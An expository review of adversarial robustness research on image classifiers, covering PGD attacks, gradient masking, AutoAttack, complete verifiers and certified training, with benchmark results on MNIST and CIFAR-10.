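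The conjecture also covers attacks that start from a perturbation that fooled another network, adjust the step size along the way, or maximize a different loss. The 100,000 runs all used the same loss and update rule, so they show only that PGD's results were consistent across runs. Some later gradient attacks found adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

Ten images are also a small sample. Even if the group had picked them at random, it would have had about a 6% chance of seeing no outliers if a quarter of all images had them.

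The histograms are too coarse to show which attacks succeeded. A network with ten classes is always right when the loss is below 0.69 and always wrong when it is above 2.3, so the loss leaves the outcome uncertain only between those values. That range takes up just 1% to 2% of the loss axis, which runs to 160 for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10 because each plot also includes the ordinary network. Two runs with different outcomes could therefore look identical.

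### Proofs for small networks

The experiments did not explain why PGD works so well on a function with many maxima. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proved that PGD quickly finds a local maximum in a simplified case. The network has one hidden layer of softplus units, which compute ln(1 + eᶻ), and it outputs a single number. The loss is the squared error. The attack starts at a random point in the ℓ2 ball of allowed perturbations, and the network's weights are random, as they are before training.

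With a small enough step size η, PGD very probably gets within a distance proportional to √η of a local maximum, within a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Under these bounds, getting ten times closer requires steps 100 times smaller and up to 10,000 times as many of them.

In the proof, the gradient never vanishes inside the ball, so every step there raises the loss by at least an amount proportional to η, and the attack soon reaches the surface. There, projection cancels the part of the gradient that points outward, and the attack moves along the part that remains. It can stop only where the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. Deng and colleagues showed that each such point is a maximum or minimum along the surface, not a saddle point (a maximum in some directions and a minimum in others). They also showed that an attack from a random start stays away from the minima.

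The theorem requires a very wide network, in which the number of hidden units grows like d^(5/2), where d is the number of inputs. For MNIST that would be about 17 million units, ignoring an unspecified constant factor. The large layer in the MIT group's network had 1,024. The perturbations also have to be small, and the limit on their size shrinks slowly as the network gets wider.

If the perturbations are smaller still, the surface has only one local maximum, and PGD finds the highest loss. Deng and colleagues suggested that this partly explains why the 2017 losses were so similar, since a smaller ball brings the maxima closer together. That explanation fits the 2017 experiments poorly, because the maxima there had similar losses even though they were about as far apart as random points.

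The proof also relies on random weights, but a defender cares about the network after training. It assumes that the network's error stays above a fixed amount everywhere in the ball, and successful training removes that error. The gradient is proportional to the error, so it shrinks too. In an experiment on MNIST with a deeper network, Deng and colleagues started PGD at the points where the loss was lowest. PGD could still raise the loss easily from those points after a few passes of adversarial training, but it had much more difficulty after many passes.

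*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) proves a bound that holds for any weights and any width. The network also has one hidden layer, but separates only two classes and uses leaky ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and multiply negative ones by a constant α between 0 and 1. The attacker again has an ℓ2 limit, here called ν.

They also changed the loss that the attacker maximizes. With z for the margin, they replaced the usual ln(1 + e^(−z)) with −ln(1 + eᶻ). Both losses rise as the margin falls, so the same perturbation maximizes both, but their slopes differ. At a margin of 5, the slope has a magnitude of 0.007 for the usual loss and 0.993 for the new one, so an attacker whose steps are proportional to the gradient moves much faster on images that the network classifies confidently. The change would make no difference to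 the ℓ∞ version of PGD with two classes, because that version uses only the signs of the gradient, which are the same for both losses.

Suppose some allowed perturbation makes the network wrong by a large enough margin, and let p* be the probability that the network then gives the wrong class. After T steps of size η, PGD has found a perturbation with a wrong-class probability p that satisfies

$$p^* \le 2p + \frac{4\nu^2}{\eta T}$$

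The last term shrinks as the attack takes more steps. Since p* is above one half, p must eventually be at least about one quarter. That doesn't guarantee that PGD fools the network. But if PGD runs for long enough and can't raise the wrong-class probability to one quarter, then no allowed perturbation makes the network wrong by the required margin.

The theorem applies only if some allowed perturbation lowers the margin to −2(1 − α)M or below, where M is the largest drop that any allowed perturbation could cause, given the size of the weights. With α = 0.01, a common choice, this threshold is −1.98M. A correctly classified image starts with a positive margin, and an attack can't push it below −M, so for such a network the theorem covers only images that the network misclassifies before the attack.

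## Have later attacks found what PGD missed?

The MIT group released the code for its MNIST network in June 2017 and for its CIFAR-10 network in July. It kept one set of weights secret for each network and invited other researchers to attack them. Attacks had to stay within the perturbation sets used in the 2017 paper. Both networks became standard targets, so researchers can now use years of attack results to test the conjecture that no gradient attack does much better than PGD.

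### The public challenges

To enter, a researcher submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test images, and the group measured how many its network still classified correctly. While the weights were secret, attackers could not use the network's own gradients. The best such entry in *MNIST Challenge* came from AdvGAN, which trains a second neural network to produce perturbations, and it reduced the target network's accuracy to 92.76%. *CIFAR10 Challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists only the group's own entries from the period when the weights were secret, and the strongest reduced accuracy to 63.39%.

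The group published the MNIST weights in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights in December, then opened leaderboards for white-box attacks with PGD as the benchmark. On MNIST, one PGD run of 100 steps left the model with 92.52% accuracy, and 50 runs from random starts left it with 89.62%. Samarth Gupta lowered this to 88.85% in May 2018. Gupta's attack also used gradients, but increased the difference between the logit of a chosen wrong class and that of the true class. In August, the Distributionally Adversarial Attack by Tianhang Zheng and two colleagues lowered it to 88.79%.

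The same attack reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.71%, compared with 47.04% for a single 20-step run of PGD. Zheng also entered PGD with ten random starts, which reduced accuracy to 45.21%, so restarts explain most of the difference. The new attack fooled the network on only 50 more of the 10,000 images than PGD with ten starts did.

The 2017 paper reports 45.8% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, though later papers often quote the group's reported result as 47.04%. The group trained two robust copies of the network, one public from the start and one secret. The 47.04% figure is for the secret copy, and the 45.8% figure is probably for the public one.

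### Defences that hide the gradient

A network can score well against PGD without being robust if its gradients don't point toward the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel at 0.4 has no effect on the rounded image, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. But an attacker can still turn the pixel from black to white by raising it to 0.51.

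*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference relied on masking. Some masked the gradient with operations like rounding. Others changed the image at random before each classification, so that a single gradient was mostly noise. Still others passed the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank towards zero or became extremely large.

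The researchers found a way around each obstacle. For rounding, they computed the network's output with the defence in place, but computed the gradient as if the defence had left the image unchanged. This is a simple case of what they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker computes the gradient using any smooth function that resembles the operation blocking it. For randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random changes. For long computations, they rewrote the problem so that the attack searched only images the defence would leave unchanged, which removed the defence from the gradient calculation. These methods cut the accuracy of six defences to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%.

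The MIT network was one of the two exceptions. Athalye and colleagues' attacks left it at 47% on CIFAR-10, and they wrote that they believed PGD adversarial training does not cause this kind of masking. They also listed some warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
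- Raising ε doesn't help the attacker, or an attack with no limit on ε still fails on some images.

Athalye and colleagues noted that the MIT group's own tests had covered all of these. But when a paper reported results on several datasets, they attacked only the network for the hardest one, so they never tested the MNIST network.

### A version of PGD that adjusts its own steps

Most researchers kept testing their defences with PGD, whose settings they had to choose themselves. A poor choice makes a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a new version of PGD.

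Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Large steps cross the perturbation set quickly but jump back and forth over a maximum, while small steps may never get far from the starting point. Taking more steps doesn't solve this. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps, the loss levelled off after the first few, except with extremely small steps, which did no better in the end.

Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to move any pixel from one end of its range to the other. It then checks its progress at set points, which for a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step length if either of these is true:

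- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss found so far hasn't improved since the last check, and the step length didn't change then either.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best perturbation it has found. If it halves the size at every check, the last step is 1/256 as long as the first. So a run searches widely at the start and closely at the end, and the schedule scales with the number of steps available. Each move also combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which steadies the attack while the steps are long.

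Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD at seven fixed step lengths, on the MIT networks and on two networks trained with a related method. Auto-PGD reached a higher average loss in every case, so a gradient attack could exceed the loss levels at which PGD had settled in the 2017 experiments. The effect on accuracy was small, though. With 100 steps and five starts, PGD at its best step length reduced the MIT CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.83%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 44.56%.

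### A loss that doesn't vanish

The cross-entropy loss can also make PGD fail. Write zᵢ for the logit of class i, pᵢ for its probability and y for the true class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

If the network is nearly certain of the true class, the probabilities of all the other classes are close to zero, and so is the gradient. The ℓ∞ version of PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so a small gradient does it no harm unless rounding turns it into zero. Suppose the true class's logit leads by 0.2, and someone multiplies all the logits by 1,000. The network still classifies every image as it did before, but the lead is now 200, and the other probabilities are around e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The usual 32-bit number format can't represent anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the gradient becomes exactly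 zero. Its sign is then zero too, and PGD doesn't move the image.

PGD on the cross-entropy loss missed many adversarial examples for a CIFAR-10 network by Matan Atzmon and colleagues. It left the network at 78.9% accuracy, close to its 81.3% on clean images. The same attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the true class's logit, reduced accuracy to 40.3%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made the cross-entropy attack much more effective.

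Carlini and Wagner's loss still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme enough rescaling could cause trouble again. Croce and Hein removed this dependence by dividing by another difference of logits. With z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest logits, their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For example, if the true class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 4 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 or adding 7 to each doesn't change the loss. It lies between −1 and 0 when the network is right and is positive when the network is wrong. A targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit in the numerator with the logit of one chosen class, and the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest.

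The choice of loss mattered more than the step length. Croce and Hein ran six versions of PGD on 43 networks. The version that was most often the strongest attack left the networks with an average accuracy of 54.8% when it used the cross-entropy loss and 50.5% when it used the DLR loss. Auto-PGD lowered these averages to 54.0% and 48.5%.

The MIT CIFAR-10 network showed no sign of this problem. PGD reduced its accuracy to 44.8% with the cross-entropy loss, 45.8% with Carlini and Wagner's loss and 46.3% with the DLR loss, so cross-entropy worked best. The DLR loss did better only in its targeted form, which aims at each wrong class in turn.

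### Two attacks of a different kind

The other half of AutoAttack works differently from PGD. FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. It uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the boundary between two classes as locally flat, then moves toward the nearest point on it. The attack succeeds if the smallest perturbation it finds is within ε.

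Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change only if the network's scores move closer to an error. The squares start large and shrink during the search. Masked gradients don't affect this kind of attack, but it gets far less information from each query to the network than a gradient-based attack does.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once on the cross-entropy loss and once toward each of nine wrong classes on the targeted DLR loss. It runs FAB against the same nine classes and gives Square Attack 5,000 tries. If any of these fools the network on an image, the image counts as an error. These are the accuracies of the released MIT networks:

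| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.53% | 87.14% |
| PGD, as reported | 89.62% (100 steps, 50 starts) | 47.04% (20 steps, 1 start) |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 90.57% | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 90.57% | 44.28% |
| FAB, targeted | 93.69% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 88.56% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 88.50% | 44.04% |

AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by three percentage points. PGD with 100 steps and five starts had already lowered it to 44.83%, so running the old attack for longer accounts for about 2.2 of those points. The new attacks account for the other 0.8, or 79 images out of 10,000. This result is close to what the MIT group had conjectured.

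Other defences did much worse. Under AutoAttack, 48 of the 49 networks without random components had lower accuracy than reported. The drop was more than ten points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 network fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, and one MNIST network from 64.25% to zero. In the MIT group's CIFAR-10 setting, seven networks with reported accuracies above the MIT network's 47.04% turned out to be less robust than it. Some of these were variants of adversarial training, so training on adversarial examples doesn't by itself prevent gradient masking.

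Even AutoAttack can miss many adversarial examples. It reduced the accuracy of a network with a discontinuous output to 18.5%, almost entirely because of Square Attack. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 tries from each of ten starts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

### Why gradients do worse on MNIST

Square Attack did far worse than the gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, as the MIT group would have expected. On MNIST it did better than all of them, contrary to that expectation. It reduced the network's accuracy to 88.56% with 5,000 queries of the output scores, while PGD reduced it to 89.62% with 5,000 gradient computations.

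The result also counts against the conjecture, because a first-order attacker can run Square Attack too, even though it doesn't use gradients. But the difference is only about one percentage point, which may or may not be "significantly better" in the group's sense.

The network's first layer offers a likely explanation. Its three working filters each compute ReLU(αx − β) for a pixel x, where α and β are constants and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If α = 1, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, an attacker can't raise a pixel below 0.2 past the threshold of 0.5. The filter therefore blocks every change to that pixel, which is true robustness. But an attacker could raise a pixel from 0.3 to 0.6 and change the filter's output. PGD can miss this because the output is flat at 0.3, so the gradient through the filter is zero and doesn't show that a large change would help. A random start between 0 and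 0.6 lands above the threshold only one time in six. Square Attack tries large changes regardless of the gradient and checks their effect.

If many pixels are in this position, PGD should depend heavily on where it starts, and on MNIST it does. PGD found 48% more adversarial examples there with fifty starts than with one. On CIFAR-10, it found only about 5% more with ten starts than with one.

Mądry and colleagues saw the same filters in both robust MNIST networks they trained from different random weights. The second layer was also unusually sparse, and the output layer had strongly uneven biases, which make the network favour some digits over others. They guessed that some digits are easier to attack, so the network learns to be more cautious about predicting them. Other MNIST networks may have learned something similar, since Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the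 nine that Croce and Hein tested and tied for strongest on the ninth.

### The dispute over masking

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) had already argued in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that the MIT method masks gradients, disagreeing with Athalye and colleagues. Their main evidence was a small experiment in two dimensions. One class of points lay on the line y = 0 and the other on y = 2, so the best boundary was y = 1. They trained a network with one hidden layer against PGD, with an ℓ2 limit of 1, and plotted the gradient of its loss.

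The gradient was close to zero everywhere except near y = 1. FGSM moved the points straight to the boundary, but PGD moved them partly sideways and stopped short of it. A one-step attack had beaten a many-step attack, which is the first of the warning signs. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell concluded that the network had learned a gradient overfitted to PGD.

This is weak evidence about the MIT networks. In the toy experiment, PGD took shorter steps where the gradient was small, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell themselves blamed its failure on this. The basic iterative method, whose step length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, reached the boundary. The step length in the MIT group's ℓ∞ attack doesn't depend on it either. A small gradient near the data is also desirable in a robust network, because it means small changes to the input barely affect the loss.

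They also tested the MIT MNIST network. They moved each test image toward every other test image in turn, as far as ε = 0.3 allowed, and checked the network's predictions. This crude attack, which used no gradients or search, reduced accuracy to 90.6%. It was stronger than a single 100-step PGD run, which left accuracy at 92.52%, but weaker than PGD with 50 starts.

Athalye and colleagues were probably right about the CIFAR-10 network, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell were partly right about the MNIST one. On CIFAR-10, one-step, transferred and gradient-free attacks are clearly weaker than PGD. On MNIST, a black-box attack beats PGD by only about a point, but this is still the second warning sign. The two sides also used terms differently. Athalye and colleagues reserved "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, which excludes the MNIST network because it learned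 its thresholds in training.

### Newer attacks

Gradient attacks have since caught up with Square Attack on MNIST. The *MNIST Challenge* leaderboard lists 88.25% accuracy under Square Attack in January 2020. A month later, Yusuke Tashiro entered a version of PGD that chooses starting points to spread out the network's outputs instead of picking random pixel values, and it lowered accuracy to 88.13%. So the gradients were informative enough if the attack started in the right places. This is the clearest counterexample to a strict reading of the conjecture, since a first-order attack found 149 more adversarial examples than PGD did from 50 random starts.

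The last two improvements on the leaderboard were 88.04% in October 2020 and 88.00% in August 2021, and the group stopped taking entries in May 2022. The best result is half a percentage point below AutoAttack's and 1.6 points below PGD's from 2017.

For more recent networks, the RobustBench leaderboard lists accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached. In April 2026, the two figures were identical for three of the five CIFAR-10 networks ranked seventh to eleventh. For a fourth, adding MultiTargeted, another gradient attack, which targets each wrong class in turn, lowered accuracy from 66.58% to 66.56%.

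The fifth network fell from 72.08% to 68.94% under Auto-PGD combined with BPDA, the substitution trick from 2018. This network uses MeanSparse, an operation that erases small variations in a network's internal signals, much as the MNIST thresholds erase small changes to dark pixels.

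## How close does PGD come to the true worst case?

Each new attack on the MIT networks found a few more adversarial examples, but no attack can show that none are left. Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds an adversarial example for an image or proves that the perturbation set contains none. Researchers have run complete verifiers on small networks and compared the exact results with those of gradient attacks.

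### Turning a network into constraints

The ReLU units are the only nonlinear part of the search for a worst-case perturbation. Between one layer of ReLU units and the next, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. The constraints that define the ℓ∞ ball are linear, since they only require each pixel to stay within ε of its original value. An attack succeeds if some wrong class has a higher logit than the true one, which is also a linear condition.

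Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, dealt with them as follows. Write v for the input to a ReLU unit and r for its output, so r = max(v, 0). The verifier first computes limits l and u that v can't cross under any allowed perturbation. If u is negative, the output is always zero. If l is positive, the output always equals v. In both cases the unit is stable, and one linear equation describes it. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, and the verifier adds a variable a that must be either 0 or 1, with four constraints:

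$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge v, \qquad r \le u\,a, \qquad r \le v - l\,(1-a)$$

Setting a = 0 forces r = 0, and setting a = 1 forces r = v. Each unstable unit therefore becomes a binary choice between off and on.

PGD can miss useful changes to pixels just below the thresholds in the MIT group's MNIST network, but a verifier has to consider them. If a filter computes ReLU(x − 0.5) and ε = 0.3, the ReLU's input v can range from −0.5 to 0.1 for a pixel at 0.3. The unit is unstable, meaning it can be off or on, so the verifier must also check the case with the filter on (a = 1). A pixel at 0.1 can reach only 0.4, which is too low to turn the filter on, so the verifier needs no extra variable for it.

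With n unstable units there are up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with n. A solver can usually skip most combinations by using branch and bound. It first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that it can solve quickly. Every solution to the original problem also solves this relaxed one, so if the relaxed problem has no solution, the image has no adversarial example. If it does have a solution, that solution may be impossible in the real network because some a is strictly between 0 and 1. The solver then picks a unit, tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately, and repeats the procedure for each case.

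Tjeng and colleagues ran this on a PGD-trained MNIST network with an average of 546 unstable units per image. The solver didn't have to branch at all for at least half of the images, but it explored more than 50,000 cases for the hardest one.

### The smallest perturbation

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, looked for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer to a chosen wrong digit. They started from an adversarial example found by a gradient attack, then used Reluplex, a complete verifier, to check whether a closer one existed. They repeated this check, narrowing the range of possible distances until they knew the minimum to within 0.001.

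Reluplex was slow, so the network had fewer than 100 hidden units, though it still classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. The researchers tested an ordinary network and a PGD-trained one. For each network, they tried to turn ten images into each of the nine other digits, which made 90 cases. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which tries to make the perturbation as small as possible, so the results are about gradient attacks in general and not PGD specifically.

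In the ℓ∞ cases that Reluplex finished, the true minimum perturbation was about 12% smaller on average than the one the attack found. The figure was nearly the same for both networks, so PGD adversarial training had not made the attack any less accurate. Carlini and colleagues took this as support for the MIT group's conjecture. However, the gap varied widely between cases. It was 30% or 40% in many of them, and for a digit 9 on the PGD-trained network, it ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target.

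In the worst cases, the gradient initially pointed away from the nearest adversarial example, and the attack found a more distant one. When the researchers first moved the image slightly toward the nearest one, the same attack found it. Taking random steps before the attack didn't help much.

The MIT group's random restarts could have failed in the same way. In a 784-pixel image, a random step typically covers only about 1/28 of its length along any one direction, so it rarely moves far toward the optimum.

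The exact minimum also tests the defence in a way that no future attack can overturn. Reluplex finished on both networks in 35 of the 90 cases. In those, PGD adversarial training raised the average smallest perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. So the training made this network more robust and didn't just hide the gradient. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the smallest perturbation shrank, by 12.8% on average.

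The 35 cases were not a random sample, because Reluplex timed out on 52 of the 90 cases for the ordinary network and only nine for the PGD-trained one. Over all 90 cases, the distance the attack found grew from 0.063 to 0.219 with PGD training, a factor of 3.5. That is probably a fairer estimate of the benefit, although it relies on the attack.

### How many images PGD misses

An attack that finds perturbations 12% larger than necessary still correctly determines whether most images have an adversarial perturbation within ε. At ε = 0.1, finding a perturbation of 0.045 instead of 0.04 makes no difference because both are within the limit. But if an image's smallest adversarial perturbation is 0.095, the attack may find nothing within the limit. The number of missed images therefore depends on how many have a smallest adversarial perturbation just below ε.

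Tjeng and colleagues counted them over all 10,000 MNIST test images. The table shows the networks for which their verifier reached a definite answer for every image. One is a PGD-trained network with two hidden layers of 200 units. The others are small convolutional networks trained to minimize an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed from a convex relaxation.

| Training | ε | Errors without attack | Errors under PGD | True worst-case errors | Share of worst-case errors PGD missed |
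|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 7% |
| Upper bound | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 6% |
| Upper bound | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 11% |
| Upper bound | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 12% |
| Upper bound | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 20% |

The last column makes PGD look stronger than it is, because it includes images that the network gets wrong without any attack. At ε = 0.4, an attacker can change the network's answer from right to wrong on 22.85% of the images. PGD did so on only 13.09%, so it missed 43% of the images that an attacker can flip. For the PGD-trained network, it missed 12%.

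The verifier also found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier timed out on some images, but the adversarial examples it found show that PGD missed at least 15% of the images an attacker could cause the network to misclassify.

PGD did worst on images whose smallest adversarial perturbation was close to ε. These images have adversarial examples only near the edge of the ball, so few starting points lead to one. Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the edge, which would make it look robust to PGD when it isn't.

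These figures are for PGD from a single random start. More starts would probably have closed part of the gap, since they helped considerably on the MIT group's MNIST network. But PGD with restarts can still miss a successful attack. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an "eight" that a small network still classified correctly after PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search found an allowed perturbation that made the network classify it as a "two".

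### Why PGD-trained networks are hard to verify

The PGD-trained network in the table was unusually easy to verify. Tjeng and colleagues also tested a PGD-trained convolutional network with the same design as the small convolutional ones in the table. At ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.10% of images and the verifier found them on 4.21%, but the verifier reached its 20-minute limit on another 3%, so the true figure is between 4.21% and 7.21%. Verification took an average of 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 seconds for the network trained on the upper bound, which had 121 unstable units per image compared with 546 in the PGD-trained network.

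Even that network was made easier to verify by an ℓ1 penalty in its training, which pushes many weights to zero and leaves the solver with fewer variables. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng, Mądry and colleagues (2018) trained the same design with PGD and no penalty. Given an hour for each image, the verifier could prove robustness for only 19 of the first 100.

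Adding an ℓ1 penalty and deleting tiny weights raised this to 89% of all test images, even though the verifier had only two minutes per image. Xiao and colleagues then removed units that were nearly always on or nearly always off, and added a penalty on unstable units. The verifier proved 94.33% of images robust, and the network still classified 95.13% correctly under PGD. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at most 0.8% of the test images.

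The method worked less well on harder problems. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the verifier proved 80.68% of images robust, while 92.05% were still classified correctly under PGD. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the figures were 20.27% and 26.78%. These gaps include both time-outs and images with adversarial examples that PGD missed, so they give only an upper bound on the share of images where PGD missed one. The penalty on unstable units also cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.7% to 40.5%.

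### Training for a proof

Certified training makes the proof part of the objective. The simplest version is interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues developed into a practical method. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes a range for every unit, one layer at a time. It then takes the lowest logit in the range for the true class and the highest for every other class. The true worst-case loss is at most the loss on these logits and at least the loss that PGD finds.

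The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, and two units compute 2 + x and 2 − x. Their ranges are 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, so the method gives their sum a range of 3 to 5, although the sum is always 4. The method ignores that both units depend on the same x. Training compensates by finding weights for which the ranges are nearly exact, but restricting the weights this way makes the network less accurate. Training with this method is faster than adversarial training with PGD. On a small MNIST network, a pass through the training set took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 for seven-step PGD.

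Newer methods combine PGD with interval bounds. One of the best, MTL-IBP, minimizes a weighted average of the PGD loss and the interval loss. Another, TAPS, uses intervals for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so the intervals' overestimate of the worst-case loss and PGD's underestimate partly cancel. Neither method minimizes a true upper bound, and the proof of robustness comes from a complete verifier run after training.

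Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compared these methods with PGD adversarial training on the same seven-layer network and carefully tuned each method. The table shows results for PGD and for the method with the highest proved accuracy in each setting. TinyImageNet contains 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Proved accuracy |
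|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| | TAPS | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

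The PGD-trained networks may be robust despite the zeros. Mao and colleagues gave their 2022 verifier up to 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images, and it failed to prove any of them robust. The true robust accuracy could be anywhere from near zero to the accuracy under AutoAttack, though the results on small networks suggest that it is much closer to the AutoAttack figure.

On MNIST, certified training did slightly better than PGD. The TAPS network is provably robust on 93.95% of images, while the PGD-trained network is robust on at most 93.83%, its accuracy under AutoAttack. But EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training, reached 95.02% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified training matched PGD's robust accuracy but lost 24 points of clean accuracy.

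Progress in that last setting has nearly stopped. Gowal and colleagues proved about 32.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images robust in 2018, and Mao and colleagues proved 35.4%. The best network in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reached 35.5%. The leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench classify well over 60% of test images correctly under AutoAttack at the same ε, but without a proof that those images are robust.

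### Verifiers in 2026

Verifiers have improved a lot since Reluplex. Most of the best ones still use branch and bound, but they replace the linear programs with faster approximate bounds that a GPU can compute for many cases at once. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, they can handle networks with up to about 100,000 units within minutes if the networks were trained to make verification easier.

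The annual competition has grown too. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026 there were eleven teams and 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck finished close behind. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

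The share of problems solved is weak evidence about image classifiers in general, because many of the problems involve small controllers or sentence classifiers. The largest network has 138 million weights, but some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The benchmark of PGD-trained vision transformers (a newer kind of image network) uses models with fewer than 80,000 weights and sets ε to 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

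Verification still takes a lot of time. For a new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six certified networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 5% of the 60,000 problems. Widening the CIFAR-10 network for ε = 2/255 raised its clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but lowered its proved accuracy from 66.0% to 60.3%. Because time-outs also rose from 6.6% to 14.3% of images, the wider network may still be the more robust of the two.

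A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. *SoK* describes work showing that an attacker can fool some complete verifiers by exploiting the way computers round numbers. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT.

Incorrect proofs are hard to catch when nobody knows the right answer. The α,β-CROWN team therefore contributed SoundnessBench, a benchmark in which some networks have planted adversarial examples. The team made these hard for PGD to find so that a verifier can't pass just by running a standard attack first.

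## Does the robustness extend to perturbations not used in training?

Nearly every attack and proof described so far stays inside the perturbation set S used in training. A low worst-case loss over S guarantees nothing about perturbations outside it, but a network could still resist some of them if training had led it to rely on features that are hard to change by any means. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network only on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, then attacked it with a version of PGD that limits the ℓ2 size instead. Its accuracy was still quite good at an ℓ2 size of 4.5, and they noted that changes this large could confuse even a person.

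An ℓ2 limit of 4.5 allows perturbations that were absent from the network's training. For example, an attacker can turn 20 black pixels completely white. This perturbation has an ℓ2 size of about 4.47, but it changes each of those pixels by 1, more than three times the ℓ∞ limit used in training.

### The ℓ2 result on MNIST

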